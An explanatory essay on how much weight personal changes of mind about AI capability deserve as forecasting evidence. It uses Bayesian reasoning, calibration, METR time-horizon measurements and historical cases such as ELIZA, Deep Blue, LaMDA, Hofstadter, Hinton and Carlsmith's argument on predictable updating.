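# How reliable are personal changes of mind about AI capability as forecasting evidence?

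## What counts as a subjective update, and how it can be checked

A subjective update is a change in a person's estimate of AI capability that rests on their own impression rather than a formal measurement. People who use or study AI systems often make such updates after one striking experience, such as a conversation, a program that runs on the first try, or a proof. When the person describes the change in public and ties it to a particular output, the account is a turning-point report. Such reports go back to the 1960s, and many readers take them as evidence of where AI is heading. Forecasters have to judge how much these reports should change their probability estimates.

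A recent example comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Two days later, the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts collected first reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One contributor, Xiaolei Wu, wrote that OpenAI's section on group theory, Wu's field, "looked unreal" because it covered almost all the major open problems there. Wu had expected such a day, "but maybe something like one year later".

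AI was a year ahead of Wu's expectations, but that year may partly reflect the gap between the product Wu could use and the model OpenAI was running. Wu had put one of the problems to ChatGPT many times without success, and later guessed that those attempts had not used the newest model or enough computation.

### Four claims that reports mix

"This output impressed me" describes one person's reaction to one output. Tim Santens, another contributor to the same page, had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction". Nobody has reason to doubt that he thought so, and if the proof is correct, a system has produced such a result once.

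"The system can do X reliably" is a claim about a success rate, so checking it requires knowing how many problems the system attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model. The 372 published results are therefore about 9% of the attempts, and the full solutions among them about 6%. Leech and colleagues rightly call this "insanely impressive", but it is far from what most people mean by reliable, and readers could not have worked out the rate from the list of 372 successes. Henry Wilton, also writing on Proofs and Prompts, objected that OpenAI had not shared its failure rates or how it selected the problems.

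The forecast "AI will do Y by a date" adds an assumption about the speed of progress, which a single output can't support. A series of dated impressions is slightly better evidence. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) summed up AI for research mathematics as "toys" in 2024, "interesting toys" in summer 2025, and "holy god" by early 2026. These impressions clearly trend upward, but they can't be converted into a quantity. In the same post, dynomight estimated a personal productivity gain of around 50%, because AI speeds up some steps of the work and leaves others nearly as slow as before.

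The claim "I was wrong before" is about a person's earlier belief. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) made this claim in August 2026 about a combinatorics problem that he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. He also argued that language models could not yet be better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced a flood of results. Something very like that flood arrived eight weeks later. When he wrote the post, Gowers fully expected the picture to change quickly, and because the post is dated, anyone can see what he believed and when.

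Most people leave no such record. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains of a "shell game" in which people who denied that AI could do something insist, once it has, that no one ever denied it, and then name a new feat that would change their minds. If Aaronson is right about how common this is, some people without a record will describe their past expectations as closer to what has since happened, and so understate how wrong they were. Others may exaggerate their old scepticism because a conversion makes a better story.

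All four claims depend on the fact that a change of mind measures how far an output differs from what the person expected. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 and someone who tests new models every week can read the same proof and change their minds by very different amounts. A large update may come from a strong system or, just as easily, from a poor starting estimate.

### Priors, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

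Probability theory has a standard way to keep the starting estimate and the new evidence apart. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines the two, most simply in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

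Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to the claim that AI systems will handle a certain kind of legal work within two years. A respected lawyer then reports being astonished by a model's draft. The forecaster judges that such a report is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds therefore rise from 30:70 to 60:70, which makes the new probability 60/130, or about 46%.

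Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 situations like this one, the claim would be true in 30 and false in 70. If the lawyer would be astonished in 60% of the true cases and 30% of the false ones, that makes 18 true cases and 21 false ones. The claim is true in 18 of those 39 cases, or 46%. The lawyer's report raises the forecaster's probability by 16 points, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

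The 30% is hard to estimate because it is the chance that this person would have been astonished anyway. If someone announces a revolution every month, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their report should barely change anyone's forecast. The ratio should be higher for someone who had tested many earlier models and publicly judged them inadequate. The size of the update also depends on the prior. A ratio of 2 takes a forecaster from 5% to just under 10%, or from 80% to 89%, so two people can treat a report identically and still move by different amounts. Bayes' rule also implies that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, which is called conservation of expected evidence.

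### Calibration and scoring

It takes many forecasts to check a forecaster's probabilities, because one event cannot show whether a probability of 46% was right. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative, because a person who always quotes the long-run average can be well calibrated without saying anything specific to the case at hand.

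Scoring rules therefore reward forecasters for being informative too. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the right probability in the legal example is 46%, a forecaster who ignores the lawyer and stays at 30% should expect a score of about 0.27, against 0.25 for one who moves to 46%. A forecaster who overreacts to the story and moves to 80% should expect about 0.36, which is much worse than the score for ignoring the lawyer.

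The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating their actual beliefs. It requires questions with a clear outcome and a date. Turning-point reports rarely contain either, so a claim like "This changes everything" cannot be scored.

### What systematic evidence can and cannot check

Systematic evidence is evidence gathered by a fixed procedure. Each kind has its own weakness, so a measurement compared with a personal impression needs some scrutiny too.

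Benchmarks are fixed sets of test tasks that researchers can easily rerun to compare models on equal terms. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Test questions also leak into training data. Even without these problems, a high benchmark score may not predict performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

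The time horizon is an attempt to put benchmark results into units that people understand. At the evaluation organisation METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success:

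P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log t)))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are numbers fitted to the agent's results. The 50% horizon is the t at which a equals b · log t.

This number is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can run by itself. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who happens to try a task from the reliable third will get a very different impression from one who does not.

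METR's time horizon estimates have become less certain as models have improved, because the test set held few long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR staff warned against relying on such figures, and that one of them, David Rein, called the measurement "extremely noisy". The trend is more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30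 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The most disputed point is how far horizons carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI has measured how its own researchers use coding agents, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures of this kind with horizons that Naam estimated from Epoch's index. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41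 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap comes from measuring task length differently, since METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the code would need less time for the same job. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a horizon on tidy software tasks as a horizon on work in general, but it is weaker evidence against the trend on those tidy tasks.

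Randomized controlled trials address the weakness of impressions most directly. Experimenters randomly assign who may use AI on which task, then compare the results, so nobody has to guess how the work would have gone otherwise. Such guesses are often wrong. In an early-2025 study by METR, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. But trials are expensive, and so slow that the models tested are often out of date by publication.

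Surveys are cheap and can reach people inside companies where no outsider could run a trial. Representative surveys also correct for the tendency of the most impressed people to be the most likely to write about their impressions. But surveys still collect impressions, and the answers depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition can shift experts' estimated dates for advanced AI by 10 to 15 years.

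Scored forecasts are the only one of these methods that tests beliefs about the future directly, but they can't be scored until the questions resolve. Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasting of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most economically valuable work) has too few resolved questions to show whose probabilities deserve trust. Someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may not do as well on events decades away.

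### Three questions for every case

Given these limits, the following sections examine, for each case, what the person saw and concluded from it, what measurements showed at the time, and what happened afterwards.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, provides an example of an update from a written prior. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

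Measurements at the time gave an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which supported the direction of that update but little else. Naam estimates that the frontier time horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours at the start of September. The 50% horizon is longer by definition, so on that estimate models had passed Cotra's median four months before the forecast date. In the same comparison, OpenAI's agents reached 80% success on the company's own research work only for tasks of about 12 minutes.

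## ELIZA, Deep Blue and LaMDA as cases of misread outputs

Cotra could check a forecast against a measured result within weeks, but observers in the older cases of ELIZA, Deep Blue and LaMDA had only an output and their own guess about what had produced it. Most experts think those guesses were wrong, though in different ways.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the conversation program ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the procedure in detail because he expected readers who understood it to stop being impressed.

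ELIZA scans a typed sentence for keywords and keeps the one with the highest rank. During the scan it swaps pronouns, so that "you" becomes "I" and "my" becomes "your". It then tries the keyword's templates in order until one fits, and builds a reply from a stock phrase and some of the user's words.

Weizenbaum gives the example "You are very helpful", which the swap turns into "I are very helpful". The first template requires the words "I remind you of", so it doesn't match. The second is (0 I are 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It splits the sentence into four parts, the last being "very helpful". The rule attached to this template is "What makes you think I am 4", so the program replaces the 4 with the fourth part and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". If the input were "You are very purple", it would print "What makes you think I am very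 purple".

In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" and ELIZA printed "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Much later the user typed the single word "Bullies", which matched no keyword. When nothing matches, the program prints a filler like "Please go on" or reuses a stored remark. Here it reused the remark about the boyfriend, printing a question about whether the bullies had anything to do with him, which looks like a therapist making a connection. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every reply except this last one depended only on the sentence just before it. Readers who found the conversation coherent had therefore supplied the coherence themselves.

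ELIZA's role as a therapist made its outputs easy to misread. If a patient mentions a boat trip and a psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum knew about this effect. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he built the program to study how people interpret and misinterpret conversation, and never meant to invent the chatbot.

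Weizenbaum's reports of users' reactions are striking but lack detail. In 1966 he wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he didn't say how many. The following year he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of an illusion of understanding, but a person typing about private matters might want privacy whatever she thinks of the machine. He also told new users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role, and the replies quickly got worse if they didn't. Some users who seemed to believe in the program may therefore have been following his instructions.

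The published conversation also calls for some caution. In *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), the research project Eliza Archaeology compared it with drafts in MIT's archives and concluded that Weizenbaum had tidied it up and probably combined several sessions. But the program could produce it. In *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), Lane, Hay and colleagues got the original code running again from a printout, and Team ELIZA used the 1966 script to recreate the conversation almost exactly. The conversation shows ELIZA at its best, with a cooperative user.

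Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit computers with understanding they lack. Weizenbaum came to see this tendency as serious, and in a 1976 book he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He had already proposed a better test of understanding in 1966, which was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told. ELIZA could not pass this test because it discarded nearly all of its input.

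The psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby wanted to treat patients with conversational programs, and Weizenbaum also forecast that technical problems would delay this for "a very long time". He had good reasons to be sceptical, but nobody can score the forecast because it has no date.

### Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, first misread IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in February 1996. In the opening game of their first match, the machine gave up a pawn for what looked like a long-term advantage. Kasparov believed computers could not judge such advantages, and he wrote in his TIME magazine article *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. He later learned that Deep Blue had simply calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back.

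Learning that Deep Blue had only calculated the pawn move reassured Kasparov. He won the match and ended his essay by guessing that he had "a few years left", but he lost the rematch fifteen months later. His forecast was too slow even though he had replaced a wrong explanation of the pawn move with the right one, because a machine that only calculates can become much stronger by calculating faster. The 1997 version examined about 200 million positions a second, twice as many as its predecessor.

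Near the end of game 1 of the rematch, which Kasparov won, Deep Blue was losing and made a strange rook move that hastened its defeat. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, said in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that a bug had made it play a random move. The statistician Nate Silver, who interviewed Campbell for a 2012 book, argued there that the move shook Kasparov's confidence. Silver wrote that Kasparov concluded the odd play "must be a sign of superior intelligence" (quoted in Boyd, 2015).

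Campbell is a good source on the bug but a much weaker one on what Kasparov thought. He had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up analysing the move, and he called his account of its effect a theory. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard passed on a flat denial to Foo: the idea was "ridiculous" and the move had no impact. Kasparov had reasons to play down an embarrassing mistake, but accounts from 1997 support him. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by Schaeffer and Plaat, describes him as exuberant after game 1. Two weeks after the match, in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov wrote that his strategy had "worked perfectly" in that game, and that game 2 was the one that left a scar.

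Retellings have obscured this by merging the two games. In a 2012 article, Finley quotes a grandmaster's praise for an "incredibly refined move" that protected Deep Blue's lead, then attributes the move to the bug. But that praise fits game 2, in which Deep Blue was ahead, whereas the bug occurred while it was losing game 1.

In game 2, Kasparov expected Deep Blue to grab material with its queen, as other chess programs would have. Instead, it played a quiet bishop move that left him no counterplay. He wrote of "a very human sense of danger", and after game 3 he suggested that human players might have been choosing the moves. He also couldn't understand how a machine could, in Greengard's words, "play like God, then play like an idiot", making that bishop move and then missing an easy draw at the end of the same game.

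Schaeffer and Plaat, computer scientists outside IBM, explain both the bishop move and the missed draw by how many moves ahead the machine could search. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of the usual three. The longer search showed that the queen move would give Kasparov compensation for the lost material, so the program rejected it. The drawing line was slightly too long for the search to find. Kasparov had assumed that a machine able to find the harder move (by human standards) would also find the easier one. Researchers have since tested this kind of inference in controlled experiments.

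Kasparov resigned game 2 because he assumed Deep Blue would not have missed a drawing line. Chess players on the internet soon found one, and his team told him the next day. Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5, so a draw in game 2 would have made it 3–3 if the other games had gone the same way. The draw is less certain than most accounts suggest, as the Chess Programming Wiki calls the position only "possibly drawn".

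The cheating allegation never gained support, although IBM did little to calm suspicion. It refused a rematch, dismantled Deep Blue, and released the machine's detailed logs only afterwards. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, analysis of the logs showed that Deep Blue had made several big mistakes.

Kasparov misunderstood how Deep Blue had found one move and wrongly believed that it would not miss a draw. But he was right that it was a far stronger opponent than in 1996, as the result confirmed. A forecaster who ignored his explanation but took his alarm seriously would have made a good forecast.

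### LaMDA

LaMDA was a language model that Google was developing in 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, talked with it at length and became convinced that it was sentient and that Google should treat it as an employee. Google said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. Google dismissed him that July, citing breaches of its data security policies.

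Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* that Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, then asked whether that was true. They suggest that such questions confirmed what he already believed.

A "yes" was weak evidence because a model trained to continue human conversations will probably agree with a friendly suggestion whether or not it has any experiences, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An easy check would have been to ask the model, with equal warmth, whether it agreed that it was not sentient. If it had agreed with that too, its answers would have depended on how the question was framed.

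Reinecke and colleagues connect the case to anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that are not human. They describe an experiment in which Andersen and colleagues sent people to look for other beings in a virtual forest that contained none. Participants were told that the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%. They reported more beings in mist than in clear air, but the chance they had been told affected their reports more. Language is a particularly strong cue for anthropomorphism. Reinecke and colleagues also cite a study in which one-year-olds watched a furry box beep in reply to a person's speech, and afterwards followed the box's "gaze" when it turned.

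These studies help explain why Lemoine believed LaMDA was sentient, but they can't show whether he was wrong. There is no agreed test for sentience, so the case against his claim is that his evidence was poor and that other explanations fit it at least as well. People could, however, check Kasparov's beliefs about Deep Blue's search depth against analysis of the moves and, eventually, the logs.

Sentience and capability are also separate questions. Lemoine could have been wrong about LaMDA's inner life and still right to be struck by how well it talked. Anyone who took the episode as a sign that language models were overrated would have been surprised by ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than six months after Lemoine went public.

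### Are experts immune?

Kasparov was the world chess champion, and Lemoine worked at the company that built LaMDA. "Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims" (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) argues that expertise offers limited protection against anthropomorphizing AI. It draws on a psychological theory that people use their knowledge of humans to explain other things because that knowledge comes to mind most easily, and that they do so more when they are lonely or need to master something they do not understand. AI researchers work with opaque systems and face strong pressure to appear competent, so Altmeyer and colleagues expect the need for mastery to affect them too. They infer this from the theory and did not measure anthropomorphism in experts.

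A 2023 paper that spread widely online reported that language models had learned literal maps of the world. Its evidence came from a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a place's coordinates from a network's internal activity. Altmeyer and colleagues gave a small, untrained network noisy coordinates mixed with random data, and a probe still recovered a rough map. A successful probe therefore does not prove understanding. However, the comparison favours the sceptics, because the untrained network received coordinates as input, while the language models received only place names.

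A second, more convincing experiment used a probe trained to predict inflation from the internal activity of a language model that other researchers had adapted to central bank statements. The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about rising prices, as it should, but also, to a lesser degree, for made-up sentences about rising numbers of birds.

Altmeyer and colleagues warn that researchers often ask how likely a result is if their hypothesis is true, but forget to ask how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. A likelihood ratio needs both, and Lemoine's question also left out the second. This advice concerns what a system is and gives little help in predicting how fast systems will improve. Altmeyer and colleagues dismissed AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry program, as "still far from AGI", which was a fair description in 2024. A reader who concluded from it that AI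 mathematics would advance slowly would have been badly wrong by October 2026.

These three stories also cannot show how often people's impressions of AI systems are wrong. Writers retell them because the observers were mistaken, and nobody keeps a matching list of people who were impressed by a system and turned out to be right. Three famous failures could come from five striking impressions or from five thousand. The way reports reach the public is a problem for any forecaster who relies on them. The stories do show specific errors that a forecaster can look for in a new report, such as asking a leading question or assuming that what is hard for people is hard for machines.

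In the chess case, people also underestimated computers. *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (Nautilus, 2014) reports that a few years before the 1997 match, Kasparov said, "No computer will ever beat me." According to Schaeffer and Plaat, most experts expected him to score at least four of the six points, but he scored two and a half.

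## Reactions to GPT-4 in 2023, and the argument that surprise should be anticipated

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, and within days people were calling it a turning point. That January, after ChatGPT earned a D on his exam, the economist Bryan Caplan had bet that no AI would get A grades on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A. "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades. GPT-4 is the wolf," Caplan wrote. Aaronson quoted this with approval in *On overexcitable children*. He also quoted Bill Gates, who had watched "in awe" as OpenAI's model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right on a biology exam.

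Aaronson then predicted that people would convert one at a time, each after seeing AI succeed at a task they "personally designed and care about", until only a small core of ideologues held out. If he was right, most of the remaining doubters could have worked out in advance that they would change their minds, so why should they wait? The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed an argument from that question two months later. Douglas Hofstadter's and Geoffrey Hinton's well-known reversals that same spring are good cases for testing it.

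### Hofstadter

Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, machines and self-reference. In June 2022, he and David Bender published in The Economist nonsense questions they had asked GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter thought such answers showed that GPT-3 had a "mind-boggling hollowness hidden just beneath its flashy surface".

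But nobody had told the model that a question might be nonsense. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, rictic (2022) tried again with an instruction to answer "yo be real" to nonsense, and flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense. In a single run, GPT-3 told the two kinds apart.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) added "I don't know" as a third option and wrote new questions. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to three meaningful questions and "I don't know" to some very easy ones, such as whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco. When it gave an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis judged that it did better than chance but was unreliable.

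A commenter on rictic's post explained why the instruction mattered. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so without a warning the model's prior for nonsense might be 1 in 10,000. The warning might raise it to 1 in 3. Reaching 80% confidence that a question is nonsense would then take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, instead of about 40,000. So GPT-3's success with the warning and its failure without it were both weaker evidence about its ability than they seemed. One of the original questions also wasn't nonsense. Hofstadter and Bender had asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and a Sudanese refugee had walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

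Within six months, the questions no longer caused new models to fail. When ChatGPT came out that November, another commenter reported that it handled all of them without any special instruction, and people who tried some of them on GPT-4 also got sensible answers. Nobody measured an error rate in these informal checks, but they were enough to show that the earlier failures had been a poor guide to what the next models would do.

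A year after the Economist article, Hofstadter told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), that it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had thought anything close to a human mind was hundreds of years away, but now he believed machines would soon eclipse people. Part of him thought "soon" meant five years, part thought it meant 20, and part had no idea.

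He still noticed errors. In the same interview he mentioned a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails at n = 1. In 2022 he had taken mistakes like this as a sign of what the system was, but by 2023 he saw them as becoming rarer. Much of his change of mind was therefore in how he interpreted the same kind of evidence.

Hofstadter was also shocked for a theoretical reason. He had expected deep thought to require loops, and was astonished that it could come from networks in which signals travel in only one direction. That description is incomplete, because a language model reads its own output back in before producing the next piece of text. Still, events have mostly gone against his theory. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, notes that AI systems now outperform most people "at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge",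 although nobody had to build self-reference into them. He concedes that a follower of Hofstadter could say the loops emerge by themselves, but doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up on Hofstadter's book would find this a useful way to think about language models.

Hofstadter's change of mind was also less sudden than it sounds in the interview. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis with him, reported in a 2019 book that he told about 20 Google engineers in May 2014 that he was "terrified". By then, one of his major predictions had failed. In 1979 he had speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and after Deep Blue he called himself "dead wrong". A music program called EMI had also shaken him. When he had a pianist play one of its Chopin imitations and a real Chopin mazurka to an audience at a leading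 music school, many of the faculty took the imitation for the original.

At that 2014 meeting, Hofstadter said he was very sceptical of forecasts of superhuman AI, but that they might be right, in which case "we'll be completely caught off guard". In 2023, when the forecasts seemed to be coming true, he told Kim that progress had "completely caught me off guard", even though he had raised the possibility nine years earlier.

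Hofstadter had been frightened for years and had sounded more dismissive in print than in private, so it took less to change his mind. This makes his report weaker evidence for a forecaster than the overnight conversion of a lifelong sceptic, which would strongly suggest that something unusual had happened.

Hofstadter's reversal was also partial. By mid-2025 he was receiving dozens of emails from people who believed chatbots had become conscious. In one reply, Hofstadter called the chatbots' writing on the subject empty and glib, and warned his correspondent about the ELIZA effect. Marcus published the reply with his permission in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* It is hard to reconcile with the interview, where Hofstadter had reasoned that systems whose words track the world have meaning, and therefore ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness. But in the reply he did not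 take back what he had said about the speed of progress.

### Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. According to the Chinese essayist 立平坐看云起 (2026), in *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者*, Hinton had expected AI to surpass people in 30 to 50 years and now spoke of 5 to 20. GPT-4 and similar models impressed him because they could reason in several steps and explain jokes, which he hadn't expected from systems he thought only analysed statistics. He had also come to suspect that digital networks already learned better than brains, despite being smaller. The second reason is a theoretical argument, which other people can examine without sharing his impression of GPT-4.

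Hinton's old range is uncertain because he gave it from memory and his accounts varied. In March 2023 he told CBS News that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. In May he told The New York Times that he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. The size of his update depends on which account is used, since the new range meets the first at 20 years but falls a decade short of the second.

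The new forecast of 5 to 20 years, counted from 2023, covers 2028 to 2043, so nobody can score it yet. It looks much better than the old one, which pointed to the 2050s or later. The mathematics results of October 2026 would be very surprising if general AI were still 30 years off, though Hong's finding that no model met the standard for an Epoch employee shows that something is still missing. The same evidence is also relevant to Hofstadter's "five years or 20", and is strong evidence against his earlier "hundreds of years".

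Hinton's views have kept changing. In spring 2026, at 78, he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence within his lifetime, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). In an October interview summarised in Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告：人类可能只剩一两年准备时间* (2026), he said that governments might have only a year or two left to prepare. He also described giving a GPT model a 30-year-old idea of his for an algorithm. Hinton chose the problem and interpreted the results, but the model designed an experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes, which would once have taken about a week.

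Hinton's best-known earlier forecast erred the other way. In 2016 he told a Toronto audience that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later, American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The first point is reasonable, because radiologists also consult with other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. But his advice was about the whole profession, and following it would have made the shortage worse.

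Hinton's dates therefore seem to have been too late for general AI, and they were too early for one occupation, so a reader can't correct his forecasts just by moving every date in the same direction. His and Hofstadter's changes of mind also aren't independent evidence, because Hofstadter brought up one of Hinton's interviews when he spoke to Kim, and some of Hofstadter's alarm may have come from Hinton's.

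### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's May 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* is about belief in AI risk, by which he means the probability that misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with people's, will cause an existential catastrophe. He starts from a pattern he saw after GPT-4, in which a company releases a better model, people try it, and many who had not been worried about AI risk become much more worried.

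Becoming more worried after GPT-4 makes sense for people who hadn't expected such a good model so soon. But Carlsmith, who had expected rapid improvement, noticed the same reaction in himself. He argues that people who can already foresee becoming more worried should include part of that worry in their estimate now.

The reasoning rests on the averaging rule called conservation of expected evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next model will impress you. If it does, you will put the probability of some claim at 40%, and if it doesn't, at 10%. Your probability now should be

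0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

Someone who says 10% today, but thinks the next model is equally likely to raise their estimate to 40% or leave it at 10%, has left out half of the futures they consider possible. If they held a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, they would value it at $10 today and be willing to sell it for $12. But they expect to value it at either $40 or $10 after the next model comes out, which averages $25. They would therefore be selling the ticket for less than half of what they expect it to be worth.

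Carlsmith shows that a rational person can sometimes predict the direction of their next update without breaking the rule, though some people take the rule to forbid this. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper, should expect to become slightly more confident. The 99% chance of a one-point rise exactly balances the 1% chance of a 99-point fall.

The rule does limit how likely a large upward update can be. The chance that a probability will ever grow x-fold is at most 1 in x, because otherwise those cases alone would pull the average of its possible future values above today's figure. Someone who gives a claim a 1% probability should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 10%. Hinton attached no probabilities to his ranges, but suppose he had once given general AI within 20 years a 10% chance, and GPT-4 had raised that to 80%. Beforehand, he should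 have seen at most a 1 in 8 chance of ever reaching 80%.

Carlsmith's main example is his own mistake. In a 2021 report, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that someone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8%, the probability of catastrophe his estimates implied if such AI were built. He realised that he would be far more worried than that when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, which he could do without seeing a new model. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

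He explains the mistake by distinguishing between his explicit model and his gut feeling. His explicit model included scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data and computing power, so he already expected better models. His gut feeling responded only to things he could see. When he first used the new models of 2023, he felt something like "fire alarm", although his explicit beliefs gave him little reason for surprise.

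"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior", a paper from April 2023, had a similar effect on Carlsmith. It described a simulated village where 25 AI characters organised a Valentine's Day party. When he saw a picture of the village, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet if asked a year earlier, he would have said that researchers were very likely to build something like this.

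He concludes that a gut feeling of unreality is weak evidence against a claim, since it usually doesn't reflect the arguments. He advises picturing future systems concretely, asking what one would believe after meeting them, and moving towards that belief now. He applies this to machine sentience too. If charming human avatars are easy to foresee, their arrival should not change anyone's mind about sentience very much. Hofstadter's case fits this account well, because he had explicitly considered being caught off guard and doing so did little to prepare him.

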